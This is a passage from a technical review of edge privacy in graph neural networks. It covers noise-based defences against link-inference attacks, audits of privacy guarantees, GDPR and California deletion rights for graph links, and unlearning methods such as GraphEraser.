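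The two graphs can be swapped in the formula, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is ln 2, about 0.69, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2. A result that has a 10% chance when the graph leaves out a certain friendship must then have between a 5% and 20% chance when the graph includes it. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The simplest way to get this guarantee is to add noise to the table of edges once and use only the noisy copy from then on. Anything the operator computes from the copy has the same guarantee, so an attacker can't weaken it by sending more queries. Wu and colleagues stress that the operator has to use the noisy copy to answer queries as well as to train the model.

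Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the precision of any attack. If a share $k$ of the pairs under attack is linked, then

$$\text{precision} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot k$$

At 1% density, this holds precision to 2% when ε is at most ln 2. Above an ε of about 4.6, the right-hand side passes 100% and the formula no longer limits anything. That doesn't mean the protection has gone. By Bayes' rule, a flag can multiply the odds of a link by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which gives a tighter limit:

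$$\text{precision} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} k}{e^{\varepsilon} k + 1 - k}$$

| ε | Simple limit at 1% density | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 50% |
| 7 | none | 92% |

Both limits assume that the attacker starts out knowing only the density and that one edge reveals nothing about another. Real attackers often know more. Someone who already thinks a link has a 10% chance of existing could raise that estimate to 18% after a flag at ε = ln 2. Edges in social graphs also depend on each other. If two people have eleven friends in common, the noisy copy contains 22 other entries that help indicate whether they know each other, and the guarantee for their own edge doesn't cover those entries.

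### EdgeRand and LapGraph

Wu and colleagues tested LinkTeller, their influence attack, against two ways of making the noisy copy. EdgeRand, which they adapted from earlier work on clustering, goes through every pair of nodes. With probability $s$ it replaces the true entry with the result of a fair coin toss, so it flips the entry with probability $s/2$. The guarantee holds if

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{2}{s} - 1\right)$$

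For ε = 1, $s$ must be at least 0.538, so EdgeRand flips about 27% of all entries. Since nearly all pairs in a sparse graph are unlinked, nearly all the flips create false links, and more than a quarter of all pairs are linked in the copy. On the image graph Flickr, EdgeRand's copies at ε from 1 to 4 were too large for the 11 GB of memory on the researchers' graphics card.

Wu and colleagues designed LapGraph to avoid this by keeping the number of links roughly the same. It uses 1% of ε to make a noisy count of the edges, and the rest to add a random number from a Laplace distribution to every entry. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and its spread is 1 divided by the remaining ε. LapGraph then keeps the largest entries as links, up to the noisy count, and sets all others to zero. At ε = 1, the count is typically off by about 100 edges, which hardly matters in a large graph.

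The table applies both rules to the Russian Twitch graph, which has 4,385 users and 37,304 friendships. Its figures are expected values calculated from the definitions.

| ε | Links in EdgeRand's copy | Share that are real | Links in LapGraph's copy | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,602,000 | 1% | 37,300 | 1% |
| 5 | 101,000 | 37% | 37,300 | 35% |
| 7 | 46,000 | 81% | 37,300 | 75% |

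At ε = 1, EdgeRand's copy contains about 27,000 real friendships among 2.6 million links. LapGraph's copy has the right size but contains only about 390 real friendships. A GNN can't learn much from either copy. At ε = 7, most of the links are real, so an attacker who recovers a link from the copy has probably found a real friendship.

The attack results follow the same pattern. Wu and colleagues tried ε from 1 to 10. LinkTeller's F1 score fell almost to zero at the low end of that range and came close to its score against an undefended model at the high end. They warn that neither EdgeRand nor LapGraph always protects against the attack when ε is above 5. At large ε, EdgeRand generally gave the more accurate model, while LapGraph's was harder to attack.

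Noise protected users with few links better than well-connected ones, although LinkTeller had done about equally well on both without a defence. With EdgeRand, this is because every user gets about the same number of false links. At ε = 5, each Russian user gets about 29, so only about 15% of the links in the copy are real for someone with 5 friends, compared with 78% for someone with 100. Wu and colleagues found no sign that predictions got worse faster for users with few links than for others.

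To judge how much accuracy the protection lost, they compared the protected models with an ordinary neural network that uses only the nodes' features and so can't leak any edges. In most of their tests, the GNN without noise was only slightly better than this network, and almost every ε that stopped the attack caused a "tremendous utility loss". The exceptions included the Russian graph at ε = 7, where the protected model still beat the ordinary network and LinkTeller did relatively badly on users with few friends. On PPI, the graph of proteins, the ordinary network beat the GNN even before any noise was added, so an operator would have had no reason to use the edges.

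### Newer ways of adding noise

GAP, a 2022 method by Sajadmanesh and colleagues, adds noise during message passing instead of to the table of edges. It scales each node's row of values to length 1, adds up the rows of a node's neighbours, and then adds noise to the sum. One directed edge can change one sum by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size. The noise may barely affect the sum for a user with 400 links, but it can completely obscure the neighbours' values for a user with two.

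*GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy loss of more than 20% for this method when it defends against attacks that infer nodes. Hiding a node means hiding all its links, so protecting single edges should reduce accuracy less.

In *EdgeRefine*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to the noisy table and try to reduce its noise. The graph's owner flips entries at random, as in EdgeRand, and sends the result to a server. The server uses the overlap between two nodes' noisy lists of neighbours to estimate how likely the nodes are to be linked. It then keeps a small number of the most likely pairs, some linked in the noisy table and some not.

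Ding and colleagues tested ε from 0.5 to 3.5, a range in which earlier methods do badly. On Cora, LapGraph stayed below 40% accuracy throughout, while EdgeRefine reached 72–73% with a graph convolutional network and 75–76% with a graph attention network. They also scored each method by the share of noise-free accuracy it keeps, averaged over all values of ε, with a penalty if accuracy drops as the noise gets weaker. With a graph convolutional network, EdgeRefine scored 0.83 on Cora and 0.99 on DBLP, against 0.41 and 0.68 for LapGraph.

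These improvements are large, but the graph may contribute very little to them. By default, EdgeRefine keeps 1% as many links as the original graph had, which is 52 links among Cora's 2,708 papers and 35 among DBLP's 4,057 nodes. Nearly every node has no neighbours, so the GNN works almost like an ordinary neural network that uses only the node features. In the 2024 study of inductive models, such a network classified Cora papers with an accuracy of 0.747, about the same as EdgeRefine, although the two studies split the data differently.

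Other results point the same way:

- When Ding and colleagues let EdgeRefine keep 50% as many links as the original instead of 1%, the graph attention network's accuracy on Cora fell from 75% to 66%.
- Halving the default to 0.5% made almost no difference on Cora and slightly raised accuracy on DBLP.
- Blink, an earlier method that keeps every pair whose estimated probability passes a threshold, got worse as the noise got weaker. On AMAP, a graph of products, its accuracy fell from 89% at ε = 0.5 to 27% at ε = 3.5. Ding and colleagues explain that it kept more and more links.

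Their main comparison doesn't include a model without any edges, which would show whether the 52 links on Cora affect accuracy. If they don't, an operator could drop the graph and get the same accuracy while fully protecting every edge.

EdgeRefine's guarantee also has a small gap. The procedure decides how many edges to keep based on the original graph's exact edge count, which LapGraph uses part of its ε to hide. Adding noise to the count would easily close the gap.

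The error measure that Ding and colleagues report as evidence of privacy can't show whether individual links are safe. They report that an attack that tries to rebuild the whole graph had an average relative error of 1.96 on Cora, where guessing the average entry would give an error of 1. But an attacker who reported no links at all would have an error of about 0.5, despite identifying none.

### Auditing the guarantee

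Even when a method is proven to protect edges, a programming mistake can break that protection. An audit tests the running code by trying to tell apart outputs made with and without one edge. In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026) audited two programs that publish a noisy copy of a graph. They picked 30 edges in each of two small networks, a karate club with 34 members and the email network of a department with 101 people. For each edge, they generated 10,000 copies from the graph with the edge and 10,000 from the graph without it.

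If an attack says "linked" for a share $T$ of the first group and a share $F$ of the second, the true ε has to be at least

$$\ln \frac{T}{F}$$

If the edge appears in 73% of the copies made with it and 27% of those made without it, ε is at least 1. Fatima and colleagues allow for chance by using a cautious lower estimate of $T$ and a cautious upper estimate of $F$. The table shows the average ε that the audit detected by checking whether the edge was in the copy, with the highest in brackets.

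| Claimed ε | Random flipping, karate club | Random flipping, email | PrivGraph, karate club | PrivGraph, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 (1.01) | 0.91 (0.96) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0 |
| 5 | 4.59 (5.02) | 4.59 (4.92) | 0.25 (0.43) | 0 |
| 15 | 6.30 (6.30) | 6.30 (6.30) | 0.41 (0.83) | 0 |

Random flipping leaks almost exactly as much as its ε permits, so an operator who chooses ε = 5 should expect an attacker to be able to exploit nearly all the leakage that setting allows. The two values just above the claimed ε are the highest of 30 estimates and could easily be due to chance. The 6.30 in the last row is the highest value the audit could have reported with 2,000 copies of each kind held back for the final check.

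PrivGraph leaked far less than claimed. It divides the nodes into communities and builds a copy of the graph from noisy counts of the links within and between them, so a single link has little effect on the copy. This may also make the copy less useful for training a GNN, which depends on which nodes are linked. Ding and colleagues note that PrivGraph's evaluation mainly covered whole-graph statistics. Fatima and colleagues measured structural similarity and did not train a model on the copies.

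They also removed the tested entry from each copy and looked for traces of the edge in its surroundings. They found essentially none with random flipping. But with PrivGraph on the karate club at ε = 5, a GNN-based attack still detected an ε of up to 0.28, about twice as much as an attack based on standard measures such as common neighbours. Removing one entry from a rebuilt graph therefore doesn't always erase the edge.

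An audit can prove that a program leaks, but it can't prove that the program is safe, because a better attack might find more. The 30 edges were also a small part of the 745 in the email network. The audit applies only if the operator publishes one copy. If the operator publishes a new copy each month with fresh noise, an attacker can combine the copies, and the values of ε add up. Twelve copies at ε = 1 give a guarantee of only ε = 12 for a friendship that appears in all of them.

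### Changing only the answers

GRID alters the model's output scores and leaves the graph and the model itself unchanged. On Cora, Lou and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the scores of linked nodes and 0.63 between those of unlinked ones. GRID changes the scores so that linked nodes look about as similar as nodes a few hops apart (three in the main tests). It doesn't make them as different as possible, because an attacker who knew about the defence could then find links by looking for unusually different pairs.

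The changes must not alter any node's predicted class, and the changes for each node can total at most a set amount, which was 0.4 in the main tests. With two classes, the largest permitted change could turn (0.9, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3). GRID alters only enough nodes to cover one end of every link that needs hiding, both to save time and to keep changes at the two ends of a link from cancelling out. On Pubmed, it altered 3,201 of 19,717 nodes, and the calculation took almost two hours.

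The table shows the AUC of two of the attacks from the 2020 study, without and with GRID.

| What the attacker has | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | AIDS | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.942 → 0.691 | 0.930 → 0.685 | 0.869 → 0.675 | 0.701 → 0.592 | 0.631 → 0.564 |
| Scores, features and part of the graph | 0.981 → 0.711 | 0.964 → 0.704 | 0.970 → 0.708 | 0.979 → 0.739 | 0.891 → 0.681 |

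GRID formally guarantees that no predicted class changes, so accuracy stayed the same on every graph (84.8% on Cora, for example). The guarantee covers only accuracy and does not limit what a different attack might find.

A different attack would probably find more edges. GRID doesn't change the predicted classes, so an attacker can still rank pairs of the same class first. By the earlier rough calculation for Cora, this gives an AUC of about 0.84 without using any scores, well above the 0.685 in the table. In the second row, the attacker who had features and part of the graph classified 69.5% of the Cora pairs correctly with GRID in place. Guan and colleagues' classifier, which also learned from known links but never queried the model, got 80.5% on its own test pairs. The attacker in Lou and colleagues' test would probably have done better by ignoring the altered scores.

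Lou and colleagues designed GRID against attacks that compare scores, but they report that it also works against two influence attacks. To do so, its noise must change when the input does, because identical noise in both answers would cancel out.

Simpler restrictions on outputs have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the service returns only labels, searching a large graph for links becomes hopeless. By the same rough figures for Cora, learning that two papers have the same label multiplies the odds of a link by about six. If one pair in a thousand is linked, that raises the chance to only 0.6%.

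Rounding the scores hides small changes, but attackers can make larger ones. In the earlier path of four nodes, raising a's feature by 10% moves b's value from 0.28 to 0.31, and both round to 0.3. Doubling the feature moves b's value to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The operator would have to round so coarsely to hide the larger change that the scores would add little to the label. Rounding takes almost no effort and is worth doing where customers don't need the decimals, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a sensitive graph.

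### Noise compared with deletion

Noise added before training protects people who never request deletion. Most users of a social network don't know that a model has learned from their friendships, and a patient may not know that a hospital recorded who shared their ward. Noise also protects links from the first query, whereas deletion happens only after a request, when an attacker may already have copied the answers that revealed the link.

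This protection makes predictions worse for everyone, however, including people who don't mind if their links are known. How much worse depends on how much the model relies on the graph. In the 2024 study of inductive models, links made predictions much more accurate on Amazon Photo but barely helped on Cora. An operator with a graph like Amazon Photo can give up some of that accuracy for privacy. With a graph like Cora, leaving out the edges is simpler than adding noise and protects them completely.

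Adding noise doesn't delete a record that a person wants removed, because the operator still has the original graph with the friendship in it. The noisy copy may well contain the friendship too, since EdgeRand keeps a true link with a probability of 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. Even when EdgeRand drops the link from the copy, the operator can't truthfully tell the person that it has deleted the record.

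The guarantee also gets weaker for someone who wants to hide several links. An ε of 0.1 for one edge becomes 1 for ten edges and about 29 for all 289 links of an average VK user. A guarantee that weak has no practical value, so a person who wants all their links forgotten needs deletion or a stricter guarantee that covers entire nodes.

Using both methods offsets some of the weaknesses of each, because deletion removes the record of an edge and noise limits how much that edge could have affected the weights. If ε is small, a model trained without the edge would have behaved almost the same way, so the operator has less reason to retrain after every request. Certified unlearning, a family of deletion methods, provides a formal guarantee of the same form.

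If the operator deletes a link from the noisy copy as soon as a request arrives, anyone who can compare answers from before and after the deletion may notice which link disappeared and conclude that it was real. If the operator makes a new noisy copy for every request, the values of ε add up for everyone whose links remain. As a compromise, the operator can delete the original record at once, collect requests, and make one new noisy copy for the next scheduled training run. The operator should tell people who request deletion that the old copy may still contain their link until that run.

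## The argument for a right to have an edge deleted

Many privacy laws let people have their records erased. Researchers who work on unlearning argue that this right means little if a company can erase a record and keep using a model that learned from it. Applied to a single edge, their argument has four steps:

1. A link between two people can be personal data about each of them.
2. A model trained on the link can disclose it.
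3. Deleting the link's row from the database leaves the model unchanged.
4. A right to deletion must therefore reach the model.

The law determines whether a link is personal data, attack experiments test whether a model can disclose it, and how the database row relates to the model is an engineering question. These answers alone don't establish a right to deletion, because no experiment can show what an operator owes the people in its graph. The argument also needs either a law that already imposes a duty to delete or an ethical reason to create one.

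### How the unlearning papers make the case

In *Graph Unlearning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from the right to be forgotten. Like other researchers, they hold that a company must delete the data from its training set and remove any influence the data had on the model. Retraining without the data does both but is slow on a large graph, so most of their paper is about doing this faster.

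Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a stronger legal claim in *Certified Edge Unlearning for Graph Neural Networks*. They give the example of a social network whose users ask it to remove sensitive relationships, and write that the owner is "legally bound" to remove those edges from any GNN trained on them. They cite privacy statutes to support this, but no ruling.

A third group gives technical reasons. Zitnik Lab's *General Strategy for Unlearning in Graph Neural Networks*, which presents the 2023 method GNNDelete, argues that erasing the data isn't enough because the model may still contain information about it. An attacker might also infer the erased item from its neighbours. The lab mentions deleting inaccurate and outdated data as well as private data. A false link to a criminal's account could raise an innocent customer's fraud score, and that customer would want the link deleted even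 if nobody outside the bank ever saw it.

These papers set different goals for deletion. Wu, Shen and colleagues want a model that is hard to tell apart from the retrained one. GNNDelete aims for a model that gives a deleted edge about the same probability as a link that never existed. Suppose two people with eleven friends in common have their link deleted. A retrained model would probably still rate them as likely to know each other, but a model that strictly met GNNDelete's goal would score them like strangers. That amounts to a right not to have the link inferred, which is much broader than a right to have a record removed. It could also backfire, because such a low score would look odd for two people who share eleven friends.

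The attack evidence best supports a right to have edges deleted from the stored graph. LinkTeller recovered friendships that were never in the training data, because the operator used them to answer queries. Deleting a friendship's row stops this if the GNN reads the live database, but a GNN that runs on a separate copy, such as a nightly snapshot, can still pass messages across the link. A deletion right that covered every copy would prevent this leak without retraining.

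The evidence that a model's weights leak edges is much weaker. In the benchmark by D'Angelo and colleagues, an attack did no better against the original model than against one retrained without the edges. Wu, Shen and colleagues report that an attacker could infer the removed edges about as accurately from their unlearned model as from a retrained one. This suggests that their method imitates retraining well, but it doesn't show that the original weights revealed the edges.

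Some people would want the weights changed anyway, because they think a company shouldn't keep benefiting from a relationship after someone in it has withdrawn permission. This is an ethical claim, so no attack result could refute it, and it would justify retraining even if the edge had left no trace. However, the benefit a company gets from one edge among billions is tiny.

### What the GDPR covers

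The first law these papers cite is the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A friendship between two named accounts easily fits this definition, and it still fits if the names are replaced with account numbers that the operator can look up. A road between two junctions doesn't fit, and a citation between two papers is at best a marginal case.

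Article 17 lets a person have data "concerning him or her" erased "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies. The examples in the table are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Ground for erasure | How it might apply to an edge |
|---|---|
| The operator no longer needs the data | Two users ended their friendship, but it is still in the training graph |
| The person withdraws consent, and the operator has no other legal ground | A user who uploaded their contacts changes their mind |
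| The person objects, and the operator has no overriding legitimate grounds | A user doesn't want a friendship to shape recommendations |
| The operator processed the data unlawfully | The operator bought a contact list from someone with no right to sell it |
| Another law requires erasure | A national statute sets a time limit for keeping contact records |
| An online service collected the data from a child | Two users became friends on the network at age 12 |

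The GDPR therefore lets people have some edges deleted, but not every edge they choose. Someone whose friendship is current, lawfully recorded and needed for the service would have to object, and the objection could still fail.

The stored graph is a database, so Article 17 applies to it directly. Whether it also applies to the weights depends on whether they contain personal data. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities' application of the GDPR consistent and expects them to take "utmost account" of the opinion. The opinion covers every model trained on personal data, but it uses "edges" to mean the connections inside a neural network, not links between people.

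The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so an operator can't assume that its model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries. Authorities must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one.

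This standard is hard for a GNN to meet because it applies to each person, and some edges stand out even in graphs where most are hard to find. A low average AUC therefore wouldn't satisfy it. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the operator took effective measures, it may find that the operator has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

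In the transductive setting, every query to a GNN about a person returns a score for someone whose data helped train the model, such as the likelihood that their account passes on criminal money. That score is about them even if it reveals no edges. An operator might reply that the score comes from the surrounding system, including the stored graph, and that the weights alone are anonymous.

Predictable links are harder to fit into this scheme. The EDPB includes statistically inferred personal data, even if inaccurate. A model retrained without a friendship might therefore fail the test if it still makes that friendship easy to guess. Removing the edge again would not help, so the operator would have to restrict the outputs or change other data.

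In the EDPB's view, the GDPR doesn't apply to running a model that counts as anonymous, even if the operator trained it unlawfully and made it anonymous afterwards. European law, on this reading, doesn't support the ethical argument that a company must stop benefiting from a withdrawn relationship. For the weights, the legal duty depends on whether personal data can still be obtained from them, and the attack evidence is weakest on that question.

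When an operator has broken the law, authorities can order it to erase part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy that authorities may take into account. It also suggests two voluntary steps that would suit edges: honouring erasure requests even when none of the six grounds applies, and letting people report that a model has memorised their data so that the operator can try unlearning. None of these passages requires an operator to retrain whenever it receives a valid request.

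### California, and changes under negotiation in Europe

California addressed models more directly in AB 1008, effective January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the state's privacy act now recognises that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) told the board of the state's privacy agency that the bill underscored existing law. A coalition that included the technology trade group CCIA (2024) asked for a veto, complaining that the bill didn't define AI systems and that its wording on them was inaccurate.

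The wording fits a friend recommender, which outputs suggested links, better than a classifier, which outputs only class probabilities. An attacker has to infer the link from those probabilities, so the classifier's operator could argue that the model never outputs it. Francis and colleagues point out that the bill was about generative AI and that it introduces ambiguities. California's right to delete also covers only information that a business collected from the person asking, so it may not cover a tie that only the other person reported.

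In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that may change the rules in Europe. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, under one amendment data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. An operator whose edges join account numbers might have used this to argue that the law didn't cover those edges. The member states' governments opposed the change, and their common position, published on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition of personal data.

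Other parts of the package could make deletion requests harder to win. noyb's *AI* (2026), a hostile account by a privacy campaign group, describes a clause that would generally treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. Withdrawing consent would then achieve less, because an operator with another legal ground can keep the data. People would instead have to use their right to object, which the governments' text explicitly mentions.

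ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a Commission proposal on sensitive data, such as health or religion, that slips into training material. The operator would have to erase it unless this took disproportionate effort. If a person's links to members of a support group reveal an illness, an operator might invoke that exception to avoid retraining.

None of this is law yet. The EU institutions can't start negotiating with each other until the European Parliament has a position, and *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament paused after a split in the largest party group.

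No court or authority in Europe or California is known to have ordered an operator to remove an edge from a trained model, though an unpublished order may exist. Until one becomes public, the claim that operators are "legally bound" to do so is a prediction about how courts would read the law.

### Withdrawing one tie without leaving

Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of request. In node unlearning, a user asks a social network to remove everything about them, so their profile and all their links are deleted from the training graph. In edge unlearning, the user wants to hide one relationship, and the features of both people stay in the graph.

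If the law offered only node deletion, an average VK user who wanted to withdraw one friendship would also lose their profile and 288 other friendships. Each of those 288 friends would lose a link without having asked to. Few people would use the right if it meant losing so much. In a hospital, removing a patient's node could also remove contacts that staff need to trace an outbreak.

Deleting a node hides more than deleting an edge. After an edge is deleted, both people's features and their common friends remain, and these are often enough to guess that the two are connected. Someone whose safety depends on concealing a relationship may need to delete several links and some profile details, or leave the service. An honest operator would tell them this before they relied on the deletion.

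Many edges aren't stored as separate records. In the hospital graph by Gouareb and colleagues, the operator works out the links from records of who was in which ward and when. Deleting the link between two patients has no lasting effect if the ward records stay, because the same rule will recreate it the next time someone builds the graph. A useful right to deletion would have to keep the link from returning.

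### A tie that belongs to two people

Suppose Ana and Ben are friends on a social network. Ana asks the operator to delete the friendship from its graph and its models, but Ben wants to keep it. The friendship concerns both of them, so under Article 17 either may request its deletion. The article doesn't require the other person's agreement, and none of its exceptions gives them a veto.

Ben's wishes can still matter, depending on the operator's legal ground. If the operator relies on consent, Ana can withdraw hers, and Ben's consent probably could not replace it for data about Ana. If the operator relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB notes that these can include a third party's, so Ben's preference would count when the operator decides whether its grounds override Ana's objection.

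How much Ben loses depends on how many other friends he has. In one layer of plain averaging, deleting Ana's link moves his value by $1/(d+1)$ of the gap between her value and the average of the rest, where $d$ is his number of links before the deletion. That is about 0.3% of the gap if he has 289 links and a third if he has two. For most users, slightly worse recommendations are a weak reason to refuse Ana, but someone with very few links could notice the difference.

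Now suppose the link records a loan from Ben to Ana, and Ben needs the record to get his money back. Article 17 makes an exception for legal claims, but only to the extent that the data is necessary for them. Ben's claim justifies keeping the loan in a ledger, but not using it for message passing or in the next training run. The operator can keep the record for Ben and remove it from the model, so that Ana isn't exposed to people who query the model.

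This compromise fails when Ben needs the model to use the link. A lender's model might score him as more reliable because he is linked to Ana, who always pays on time. If she withdraws the link, he might lose a loan. The papers on unlearning don't resolve this conflict. Wu, Shen and colleagues assume that "any user" can submit a request, without saying whose edges it may cover.

Letting either person withdraw the tie is a better default than requiring both to agree. The case for requiring both is that a shared record belongs to both, but this would give a veto to the person someone may be trying to get away from, such as a violent former partner. A disclosure also can't be undone, while Ben can usually show in other ways that he is reliable. The lender should then make sure that it doesn't treat the missing link as a bad sign. This default is an ethical judgement, and people who put more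 weight on Ben's interests could reasonably reject it for lending while accepting it for friend recommendations.

The operator also has to decide what to tell Ben. A notice would reveal Ana's request, but if Ben hears nothing, he may upload his contacts again and restore the link. To prevent that, the operator would need a list of pairs it must not connect, and this list would record the tie that Ana wanted forgotten. Replacing the names with scrambled codes helps only a little, since the operator can compute the code for any pair and check it against the list. The operator can at least restrict access to the list and never train on it.

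### Exceptions, cost and effects on others

Article 17 has exceptions for free expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, research and archives, and legal claims. Some of these would block requests that sound reasonable. A person who moves criminal money has a motive to ask a bank to delete the links that expose them, but a bank with a legal duty to look for such accounts could refuse. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one edge would rarely do that, but deleting many might, especially if the people who ask for deletion differ from those who don't.

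The basic right to erasure has no exception for cost. Article 17 mentions cost only in a separate requirement that operators who have made data public inform others who use it. According to the EDPB, authorities may still consider technical and financial feasibility when they choose a remedy.

Operators can also retrain less often by handling requests in batches. If VK's users asked to delete one in a million of its graph's 28 billion edges each year, VK would receive 28,000 requests. Retraining after each one would be impractical, but a monthly training run could handle about 2,300 at a time. Meanwhile, VK could delete the edges from the stored graph as requests arrived. A court would have to decide whether a month is an "undue delay" in removing the edges' influence from the weights, and faster unlearning methods might shorten the wait.

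Deleting an edge can change predictions for other people too. For a model with k layers, Wu, Shen and colleagues count every node within k hops of either end of the edge as affected. GNNDelete is explicitly designed to preserve predictions in the neighbourhood. Losses of accuracy matter most where a wrong prediction can hurt someone, as in a hospital, and there the operator should measure them before deploying the changed model. But any deletion right involves some loss of accuracy, and a small loss isn't a sufficient reason to keep using a person's data against their will.

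A deletion request can also reveal that a link is sensitive. People seldom delete links they don't care about, so an outsider who compared the model's answers before and after a deletion might learn which link someone wanted to hide. The operator can make this harder by removing requested links together with many others. If only 100 of 10,000 removed links came from requests, and the rest from closed accounts and expired records, a removal that an outsider spotted would have a 1% chance of being a requested one. The operator could group removals from the model's weights by waiting for the next training run. To group them in the stored graph, it would have to delay the deletion, which leaves the link exposed for longer. A person in immediate danger may prefer the quick deletion, and the operator should let them choose.

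### Requests made to damage the model

Some requests may come from attackers who have no interest in privacy. In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) studied an attacker who adds accounts to a graph, waits until the operator has trained on them, and then asks for their deletion. The attacker knows the training graph but can't see the model or its outputs, so they develop the attack on a model of their own. They choose the new accounts' features, links and labels so that the operator's model works normally at first and loses accuracy only when the operator unlearns those particular accounts. Across several datasets and unlearning algorithms, small sets of requests caused significant drops in accuracy.

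The study covered the deletion of whole nodes, but an attacker might try something similar with edges by linking accounts they control and later asking to have the links deleted. Requiring both account holders to agree would not prevent this, because the attacker would hold both accounts.

Zhang, Wang and Wang overstate the law when they write that the operator can't deny such requests because the law mandates deletion. An invented account may not correspond to any real person, real people still need one of the six grounds, and Article 12 of the GDPR lets operators refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. In practice, though, a single malicious request may look just like an honest one.

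The attack exploits the faster methods that operators use to delete data without fully retraining the model. If the operator retrains from scratch without the attacker's accounts, the new model has never seen them and the attack fails. An operator that uses a faster method can test the changed model on held-out labelled data and retrain if accuracy has fallen. To guard against abuse, it can run this test after every deletion without having to decide who is honest, so the risk of abuse is a poor reason to refuse requests.

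## How an edge is removed from a trained model

An operator can delete an edge from its stored graph almost instantly. Changing the model's weights to what they would have been without the edge is harder, because one edge affects the outputs of many nodes, and training fit the weights to all of those outputs together.

### How far one deletion spreads

Suppose we delete the link a–b from the same four-node path, a–b–c–d, this time using Kipf and Welling's weighting. In the first layer, a and b change because each loses a neighbour. Node c also changes, although it keeps both its links, because the weight on the link between b and c depends on how many links b has. That weight rises from 1/√(3·3), or 0.33, to 1/√(2·3), or 0.41. In the second layer, c passes its changed value to d, which is two hops from the deleted edge.

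In a graph convolutional network with k layers, deleting an edge can change the output of every node within k hops of either end. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Unlearning*, point out that the range is only k−1 hops in several other common GNNs, such as GraphSAGE and graph attention networks, because the number of links a node has doesn't affect the weight of the messages it sends. Most earlier unlearning methods used the same range for every kind of network. An operator can find the affected nodes without analysing the network by running a copy with random weights on the graph with and without the edge and comparing the outputs.

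The number of affected nodes grows quickly with each hop. If two VK users and all their friends each have 289 links, the average, then about 166,000 people are within two hops of the two users' friendship, assuming no friend circles overlap. Overlap would make the real number smaller. Larger forget sets can affect most of the graph. When D'Angelo and colleagues removed a random 5% of edges, 53% of nodes in Citeseer, 85% in Cora and 94.5% in Pubmed were within two hops of a deleted edge.

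These ranges hold only if the weights stay fixed. Retraining spreads the effect further. If a labelled node is within range, its training error changes, so retraining produces slightly different weights. All nodes share those weights, so predictions can shift even for nodes with no path to the deleted edge.

### Retraining the whole model or one part

Full retraining starts again from new random weights. Nothing in the new training depends on the deleted edge, so the final weights contain no trace of it. Retraining takes a few seconds on Cora or Citeseer and can take hours on a graph with a billion edges.

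GraphEraser, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, limits how much has to be retrained:

1. Divide the nodes into parts of similar size, keeping closely connected or similar nodes together.
2. Train a separate GNN on each part.
3. To classify a node, run all the GNNs and take a weighted average of their scores. The operator learns the weights of this average from a sample of nodes.
4. When a deletion request arrives, retrain only the GNN whose part contained the edge.

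The parts have to be similar in size, or most requests would fall in the largest one. On Cora, a standard method for finding communities produced parts ranging from 2 to 113 nodes, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues set a maximum size. They used 20 parts for Cora and 100 for Physics, a graph that links physicists who have co-written a paper.

GraphEraser doesn't train on edges between two parts of the graph, so deleting one requires no retraining. But the operator may have used that edge to decide where to divide the graph, and the division isn't redone after the deletion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore describe GraphEraser as approximate unlearning, even though it retrains any affected GNN from scratch.

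The table shows F1 scores for graph convolutional networks, using the better of the researchers' two methods of dividing the graph. The CS graph links computer scientists who have written a paper together. The speed-ups are averages over 100 random requests to delete a node, and the researchers report similar results for edges.

| | One GNN | GraphEraser | Network without edges | Speed-up over retraining |
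|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.739 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 4.2× |
| Citeseer | 0.493 | 0.450 | 0.587 | 3.1× |
| Pubmed | 0.748 | 0.718 | 0.868 | 5.4× |
| CS | 0.903 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 19× |
| Physics | 0.947 | 0.858 | 0.950 | 36× |

GraphEraser saves the most time on Physics, but an ordinary neural network that uses no edges does better there than either GNN. An operator could use that network and never have to unlearn an edge. Of the five graphs, only Cora had edges that helped this kind of GNN, and dividing the graph removed about three quarters of that benefit. Other kinds of GNN lost less. GraphSAGE's score fell only from 0.956 to 0.933 on Physics, and on Citeseer the divided version scored higher, at 0.716 against 0.668. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining several models may have helped.

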